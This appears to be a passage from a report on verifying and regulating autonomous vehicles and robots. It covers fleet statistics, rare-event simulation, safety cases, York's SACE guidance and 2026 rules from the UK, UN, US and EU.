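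The faulty release put the same flaw in every car that ran it, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. Seven cars that enter the same closed lanes on the same day are therefore closer to one failed trial than to seven. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, so a fleet's miles provide less evidence than their number suggests about any fault the cars share, particularly one that appears only in an unusual situation.

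People who favor judging these systems by outcomes can fairly reply that monitoring did find the school-bus fault, nobody was hurt, and Waymo could change its whole fleet in two weeks, which no authority can do with human drivers. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin that morning. Perhaps Waymo's cars pass school buses less often than people do, even with the fault. Outcome data could answer that question if somebody counted encounters with buses as well as violations. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report includes no figures.

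But the fix depended on the cause, which a count of violations does not show. The software needs to be changed if it wrongly classifies the car as blocking the bus, whereas a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer needs better training or a clearer picture on the screen.

Averages also don't show whether a car drove appropriately in a particular case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. NHTSA (2026) records minor injuries, a crossing guard nearby and other children in the street. An average counts this as one more injury crash. Whether the car should have been going slower past parked vehicles while children were arriving at school depends on what it had detected and how it chose its speed.

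### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers use *scenario testing* to try to find such faults before the cars reach the street. They describe a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and vary its details. Five details with ten values each give 100,000 versions, too many for a test track but manageable in simulation. Engineers can repeat the same scenario after every update. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA is planning its own driving tests.

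A scenario test can only catch faults that its author thought to check for. A school-bus test that ended once the car stopped would have passed the faulty release, because the cars did slow or stop at first. To catch the fault, the test had to keep the bus standing long enough for the car to decide that it was in the way.

Scenario tests also don't show how often a failure will happen. Simulating ordinary traffic does, but rare events hardly ever turn up, as with statistical model checking. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous events common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this method.

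1. Simulate a batch of runs and score each by how close it came to a crash.
2. Select the most dangerous runs.
3. Change the simulated traffic so that runs like these become more likely.
4. Repeat until crashes are common.
5. Simulate a final batch, and give each crash a weight that cancels the change.

If P(x) is the probability of run x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, the estimated crash probability over N runs is

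(1/N) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the runs that crash

Suppose a worker steps out too close to the inspection robot in one of every 10,000 passages, and the robot hits the worker in 40% of those cases. The true risk is 0.00004 per passage. Ordinary simulation needs about 9.6 million runs to estimate this to within 10%. If the engineers make the worker step out in half of all runs, about 200 runs in 1,000 end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by the true probability of stepping out divided by the simulated one, 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 200 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00004, which matches the true risk. This method needs only about 1,500 runs for the same precision, roughly 6,000 times fewer.

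This example is unusually favourable because the engineers already know which event is dangerous. In a highway scenario where the algorithm had to identify the dangerous events itself, O'Kelly and colleagues measured a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over ordinary simulation. Feng and colleagues (2023) reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres, and made this practical by learning only from the moments that mattered for safety.

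### Whether the simulator is realistic

Importance sampling estimates risk faster, but only for the simulated world. If workers step out once in 1,000 passages rather than the assumed once in 10,000, the robot's risk is ten times the estimate. A million more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The method is especially prone to such errors because it relies on the probabilities of unusual behaviour, for which engineers have the least data.

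The simulated sensors can be wrong too. A car that recognises every simulated traffic cone may miss real ones that are dirty, fallen over or lit from behind. Simulated people may not react to the car as real people would, a problem that also weakens conformal margins.

Engineers can test a simulator by using it to predict the results of physical trials before running them. If it predicts that a robot will stop in 1.2 metres and the robot takes 1.6, they know that the model of the brakes or the floor is wrong. They can repeat trials of ordinary braking many times, but they can't stage enough near-collisions with real people to check the rare cases that the simulator was built to explore.

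### Letting the methods correct one another

Webster and colleagues use this kind of comparison throughout verification. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), they combine formal methods, simulation and experiments with people to check BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a human co-worker. They chose the handover because it is the most critical part of their shared manufacturing job. The simulator ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker, and volunteers then worked with the physical robot.

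The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends combining proof, simulation and physical tests because the methods complement one another. Proof is precise but may need an abstract model of the system, physical tests are realistic but can hardly be exhaustive, and simulation lies between the two.

When two methods disagree, the engineers look for the cause, fix the robot, formal model, simulator or written requirement as needed, and repeat the checks until the results agree. For the inspection robot, a model checker might prove that it always leaves a hot aisle, while in simulation it sometimes stays there. The engineers might find that every turn succeeds in the formal model, whereas the simulated wheels can jam. After they add jammed wheels to the model, the checker looks for every sequence of events in which a jam leaves the robot stranded,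 including ones the simulation never reached. A physical test might then show that the wheels jam more often than they do in the simulator.

The handover study mainly demonstrates this process on one short task. Its claim that combining the methods gives more certainty than any one method is reasonable, provided that the methods can fail in different ways. All three can give the same result and still be wrong if they test a bad requirement, such as the averaging rule at aisle 7, or if the model, the simulator and the laboratory all leave out the same situation.

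Corroboration matters most for machines that will never have a large operating record. Waymo can learn from hundreds of millions of miles, but a radioactive store with one robot that enters 20 aisles a day needs 150 days to collect 3,000 attempts, and an update on day 149 could force the operator to restart the count. The robot also has to enter the aisles before that evidence exists, so the case for its first entry has to come from proofs, simulations and tests outside the radioactive area.

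## Safety cases and what regulators ask for

Before the inspection robot first enters the store, its operator may have a model-checking result, an estimated probability of unsafe entry, some braking tests and several thousand simulated runs. Each result depends on assumptions, which may contradict those behind another result. A safety case joins the results into a single argument that other people can check. Its top claim states what the robot is safe enough to do, and where. Sub-claims divide the top claim into parts that engineers can support separately, with evidence and stated assumptions. A careful safety case also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail.

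Safety cases are older than autonomous robots. Britain, for example, began to require them from offshore operators after explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

### A small safety case for the robot

Suppose the top claim is that the robot is safe enough to inspect drums in this store, on dry floors and at up to 1 m/s, with nobody at the controls. A short version of the argument might look like this.

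| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely enters an aisle above the dose limit | Model checking of the entry rule; 100 detector trials with two misses | The detector works as it did in the trials | The detector has drifted and reads 30 per cent low |
| The robot hardly ever hits a drum | Tests of the planner; tests of a guard that stops the robot | The planner and the guard fail independently | Both use the same laser scanner |
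| If the robot breaks down, somebody can fetch it safely | Dose map; a practice recovery | Dose rates have not changed since the survey | A drum has split |
| If the floor is wet, the robot stops or leaves without harm | Braking tests on wet concrete | The robot recognises a wet floor | The moisture sensor misses a thin film of water |

The first sub-claim needs both pieces of evidence, because a proof about the robot's beliefs does not show how often those beliefs are wrong. With the earlier figures, the chance of at least one unsafe entry in 200 attempts is 18%. A reviewer cannot judge from the word "rarely" whether that is acceptable, so they should ask the operator to replace it with a numerical limit. If the limit is 5%, the sub-claim is false, and the engineers need a better detector before the robot goes in.

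Because the planner and the guard use the same scanner, multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how often the robot hits a drum, even if both test results are correct. Suppose the planner steers towards a drum once in every 1,000 approaches, and tests with pale drums show that the guard fails to stop the robot in one of every 100 such errors. If the two failures are independent, the robot hits a drum once in 100,000 approaches. But suppose half of the planner's errors happen because the scanner has missed a dark drum. The guard then fails in all of those cases, as well as in 1% of the others, so the robot hits a drum about once in 2,000 approaches, or fifty times as often.

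Engineers can respond to a defeater by measuring it, changing the design or narrowing the claim. Here they could drive the robot at dark drums to measure how often the scanner misses them, or limit the top claim to stores where every drum is pale. They could also give the guard a bumper switch, but the switch works only on contact, so the sub-claim would have to be about damaging drums instead of hitting them. The engineers would then need evidence of how hard a slow robot can push a drum.

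### York's method

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage method for building safety cases, published by the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, look for hazardous decisions, specify safe behaviour, and turn that specification into requirements for each part of the system. They then justify the design, look for failures it could introduce, deal with operation outside the expected conditions, and verify the result. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template of claims with the evidence they have produced.

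Autonomy affects the analysis most in the second stage. For each decision the system has to make, engineers list what might be true, what the system might believe and what it might do, and this list is short for aisle 7.

| True dose | Robot's belief | If the robot enters | If the robot turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Hazard: the rule is wrong | Safe |
| High | Low | Hazard: the belief is wrong | Safe by luck |
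| Low | High | Safe by luck | Drum not inspected |
| Low | Low | Safe | Drum not inspected |

SACE treats entering a hot aisle as one hazardous scenario regardless of what the robot believed, because the belief is only a possible cause. Engineers still need to know what the robot believed to choose a remedy. Turning back can also be unsafe. In one of the York examples, an insulin pump harms a patient by leaving the infusion rate unchanged while their blood sugar rises. Similarly, a robot that turns back from a cool aisle may leave a leak undiscovered.

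To find failures in the design, engineers go through each component with a list of prompts, such as "more" (the camera software reports two objects when there is one) or "part of" (it detects only part of an object). Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra prompts for autonomous systems, such as "erroneous but credible", which describes a detector that shows a dose of 8.4 when it should show 12.

Following SACE is less certain to remove the shared scanner. Hawkins and colleagues say that a runtime monitor should be independent of the components it watches "but may take the same inputs", so a developer could follow this advice and still use one scanner for both the planner and the guard. They also assume that the developer's ordinary safety process looks for common causes of failure throughout. That search should find the scanner if somebody considers the planner and the guard together.

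### Decisions outside the expected conditions

The safety case for a conventional machine can often rely on a human operator to deal with unusual situations. An autonomous system may not have one, so SACE splits the top claim into two parts, covering operation inside and outside the conditions the system was designed for. For the second part, the developer must show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, has a strategy for reducing risk beyond it, and moves safely between the two states.

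Recognising the boundary is difficult. The system may be approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside or coming back in. In each case it may react too early or too late, raise a false alarm, miss the change, or hold on to its conclusion for too short or too long a time. Sometimes no sensor measures the condition directly, so engineers have to use a substitute. In one example, a car that is safe only up to a certain intensity of rain treats the fastest wiper setting as the limit, which is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the true limit. The inspection robot could treat slipping wheels as a sign of water in the same way, but only if the wheels slip before the floor is wet enough to double the robot's stopping distance.

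The best strategy is often to return to earlier conditions. For example, a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise. A car in a storm cannot change the weather, so its designers need another plan, and handing control to a person is the obvious candidate. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. At 1 m/s the inspection robot would travel 35 metres in that time, so it should stop before it asks for help. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that operators lose skills they seldom use, and that an operator who doesn't understand why the system is acting as it is may override a safe action and make matters worse. This risk is a direct reason to include evidence about explanations in a safety case.

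SACE does not remove the problem of unforeseen situations, because its description of the world beyond the boundary includes only what engineers can imagine, a limit stated in the guidance. A general strategy such as "slow down whenever several predictions fail at once" covers some of the rest, though nobody can say how much. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It stops at deployment, so it would not by itself have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, which a later update introduced. The York group is more reserved about proof than Fisher. They want developers to use formal verification cautiously and together with testing, because it is hard to show that the formal model resembles the real system.

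### Whether a safety case persuades only its authors

An engineer who sets out to argue that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The York templates do little to discourage the habit, because the favourable claims are already written and the engineer fills in the gaps.

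In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and had missed the dangers behind the fire.

SACE requires a reviewer who is independent of the design work to check the argument, and suggests that for high-risk systems this person may have to come from another organisation. This helps only if the reviewer scrutinises the argument properly. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for approving the safety case without doing so. Even a diligent reviewer may read only what the author chose to include. If the robot's safety case described the planner and the guard in separate chapters and named the scanner in neither,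 nothing in it would look wrong.

A better reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the argument. In *eliminative argumentation*, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, confidence in a claim grows as engineers find reasons to doubt it and then remove them. A safety case with no recorded doubts would therefore earn little confidence, which gives its author a reason to record doubts instead of leaving them out. The author can still choose doubts that are easy to remove. Operators could test for this by planting a known fault in a safety case, such as the shared scanner, and seeing whether the reviewers find it.

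Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more concerned with risk. Keeping them seems right, since without them the regulator would have to construct the safety argument from the raw test results.

### Reactions, rules and principles

SACE leaves the choice between testing and proof to the developer. Fisher and colleagues' certification framework instead bases that choice on the kind of decision, and divides an autonomous system into three layers.

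| Layer | What it does | In an unmanned aircraft | In the inspection robot | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Steering and braking | Simulation, tests, proofs about control |
| Rules | Follows written rules in normal conditions | Rules of the Air | Entering an aisle only below the dose limit | Model checking, static analysis of the code, runtime monitoring |
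| Principles | Decides when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Airmanship | Choosing between a hot aisle and a worker standing in the way out | Model checking of explicit priorities; otherwise scenario tests |

Under the framework, requirements could also come from the tests people take to get a licence. If a person needs a licence to do the job, developers can work out how to test software for the same skills and knowledge. They can use simulation to test the physical skills required of a pilot. A written exam can't establish that software is able to apply the rules, because the software could just store the answers, so developers have to run scenarios or prove properties of the program. They only need to test what the system will be used for, so an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't have to pass a landing test.

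However, licences also assume many abilities, such as a pilot's ability to recognise a noise as bad without having heard it before. Most of the work on the principles layer is writing these abilities down. The law may not help with this. Fisher and colleagues mention that German drivers were not allowed to break a speed limit even to save a life, so a car that exceeds the limit to avoid an accident might be following a sensible principle and breaking the law.

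The framework treats existing techniques and regulations as sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of a self-driving car. Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall suggests they are not, since a closed lane is a routine situation. The framework also depends on the software having separate layers. An end-to-end network has no rules layer to model-check, so the developer can rely only on tests and statistics for all three kinds of decision.

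Fisher and colleagues suggest that explanations of safety-critical systems may need to focus less on describing single actions to users and more on showing regulators how the system works. Whether regulators want such explanations depends on the industry and the country.

### What the rules demand

Most regulators ask for some mixture of insight into how a system decides, evidence of how well it performs, and proof that the company manages safety properly.

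| Rules | Position in 2026 | What the company has to provide | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site licences | In force | An adequate safety case for each operation that may affect safety | Managed process, with insight where the argument needs it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed rules to follow | Evidence that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally; honest safety information | Outcomes and managed process |
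| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June | Audited safety management, a safety case, recorded data and monitoring in service | Managed process |
| US behavioural competency tests | Planned | Passing results in set tests | Outcomes |
| EU aviation agency's rules on machine learning | Proposed in November 2025 | Controlled training and data; explanations suited to each user | Insight and managed process |
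| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Logs, instructions and human oversight | Managed process, with some insight |

### Nuclear sites and British roads

A British nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to identify the limits within which the operation is safe. The operator must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither duty refers to artificial intelligence or requires decisions to be explainable. For software that matters to safety, the Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for good development practice and checks by people who did not build it. In practice, an opaque planner is harder to check, so its developer needs a stronger safeguard or must claim less for the planner in the safety case. The 2021 white paper's call for transparent decision-making is advice, not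 a licence condition.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each approved vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information the authorities need. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame.

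Those offences address what went wrong after the Cruise crash, when the company had facts that regulators lacked. They do not specify how much of the system's decision-making a developer must reveal. That depends on secondary legislation and guidance, which *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes as still to come in July 2026.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted matching rules for automated driving under two international agreements. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, all the major car markets supported them, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain.

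After adoption, each country still has to bring the global technical regulation into its own law before it is binding there. For Regulation No. 185, a United Nations notice (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and starts a six-month period in which member countries can object. An official quoted by CTV News expects Regulation No. 185 to take effect in January 2027.

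The central standard is that an automated system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). This standard is higher than most crash statistics can test. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody keeps separate figures for careful drivers. In Austin, for example, five drivers passed the school bus when a careful driver would have waited.

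Manufacturers therefore have to argue that they meet the standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on claims, arguments and evidence rather than explicit performance figures, and that authorities could audit a manufacturer or ask for further tests. The co-chair of the group that wrote the rules similarly said, in remarks recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

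UN News (2026) adds that auditors must examine safety management over the system's whole life, and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict criteria for credibility. The system must record safety-relevant data. Bennett Jones notes that it must not rely on learning that changes its behaviour in real time. This ban keeps the car on the road the same as the one assessed in the safety case, at least until its software is updated.

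A rule with few fixed tests leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Under the agreement behind Regulation No. 185, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority. Common guidance would make this harder. A draft was due for discussion in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's aims as clarifying what evidence manufacturers should supply and helping authorities apply the rules consistently. In June, the FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

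### The American plan for driving tests

The United States voted for the UN rules but is planning a different approach at home. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the road-safety regulator NHTSA, told Stillman that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. It would first seek public and industry comments and aim to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Morrison wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

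American law partly explains this preference. Carmakers certify their own vehicles without the regulator's prior approval, and federal safety standards have to be objective. A safety case fits this system poorly because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether its argument is good enough, whereas a test of whether the car waits behind a stopped school bus produces the same result whoever runs it.

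NHTSA is also removing requirements that assume a human driver. It has proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping the rules on how well the vehicle must brake. This is a convincing use of performance regulation, since a pedal adds no safety if nobody will press it.

### Aviation and the EU AI Act

The EU's aviation agency, EASA, asks for more insight than the road regulators do. Its guidance of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside one. Developers have to control and document how they collect data and train the model, which EASA calls learning assurance. They also have to give pilots and other users relevant explanations, at a suitable time and in suitable detail, and record data for engineers and accident investigators. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for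 such rules. The explanations have a clear use in these systems because a person still takes part, but the guidance does not yet settle what an aircraft with no crew should explain, or to whom.

The EU AI Act applies across industries, and its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must keep logs automatically. Providers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and must supply instructions that let the organisations using them interpret their output. For some high-risk uses, people affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the part the system played. This right does not cover systems that protect critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, which are among the closest on the Act's list to the systems discussed in this report.

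Most of these duties do not apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026.

Other developers have more time than they expected. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

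### When an approval depended on information

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information. That ground concerned what Cruise had disclosed, not how its software made decisions.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer failed to get approval because a decision component was opaque. Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, and a developer who expects a refusal can change the design or withdraw before the regulator decides. Even a published summary of the main claims and unresolved defeaters would show others what persuaded the regulator.

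### Tests or inspection

Carmakers have good reasons to prefer rules about performance. A test sets the target in advance, treats competing designs alike and does not require carmakers to hand over trade secrets. It also lets them replace a hand-written planner with a learned one if the learned one drives better. But carmakers can want this certainty and still support safety cases. The international carmakers' association welcomed the UN drafts, according to the record published by GlobalAutoRegs, and CTV News quotes the official as saying that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks". A single safety case that many countries accept may be more useful to a global company than a set of American tests.

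The critics in Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency* do not trust companies to report on themselves. Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent truck drivers, wants independent oversight and full public accountability. That request isn't unreasonable just because his members have jobs to lose. Representative Kevin Mullin objects that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill for a national framework, does not meaningfully require companies to record more data than the crash reports NHTSA already collects. He also wants the bill to specify that miles travelled must be on public roads, because a company could otherwise count miles on a test track or in an empty desert.

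Mullin is right about mileage, but when he and Spencer ask for transparency, they are mostly asking for better evidence of outcomes. A company could meet all of Mullin's demands with a planner that nobody understands. The demand to inspect the decision-making itself comes mainly from engineers such as Fisher.

The case for inspection is strongest where a published test would miss the fault. If NHTSA tests whether cars stop for school buses, every manufacturer will make sure theirs do, which is useful. But Waymo's faulty release might still have passed, because its cars usually stopped and then moved off too early. An inspector who compared the release with the previous version could have asked how the new predictions would affect older features. However, the inspector needs access, time and enough skill to ask the right question. A regulator could use tests for the situations it already knows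 about and require an updated safety case whenever a release changes how the car predicts or decides.
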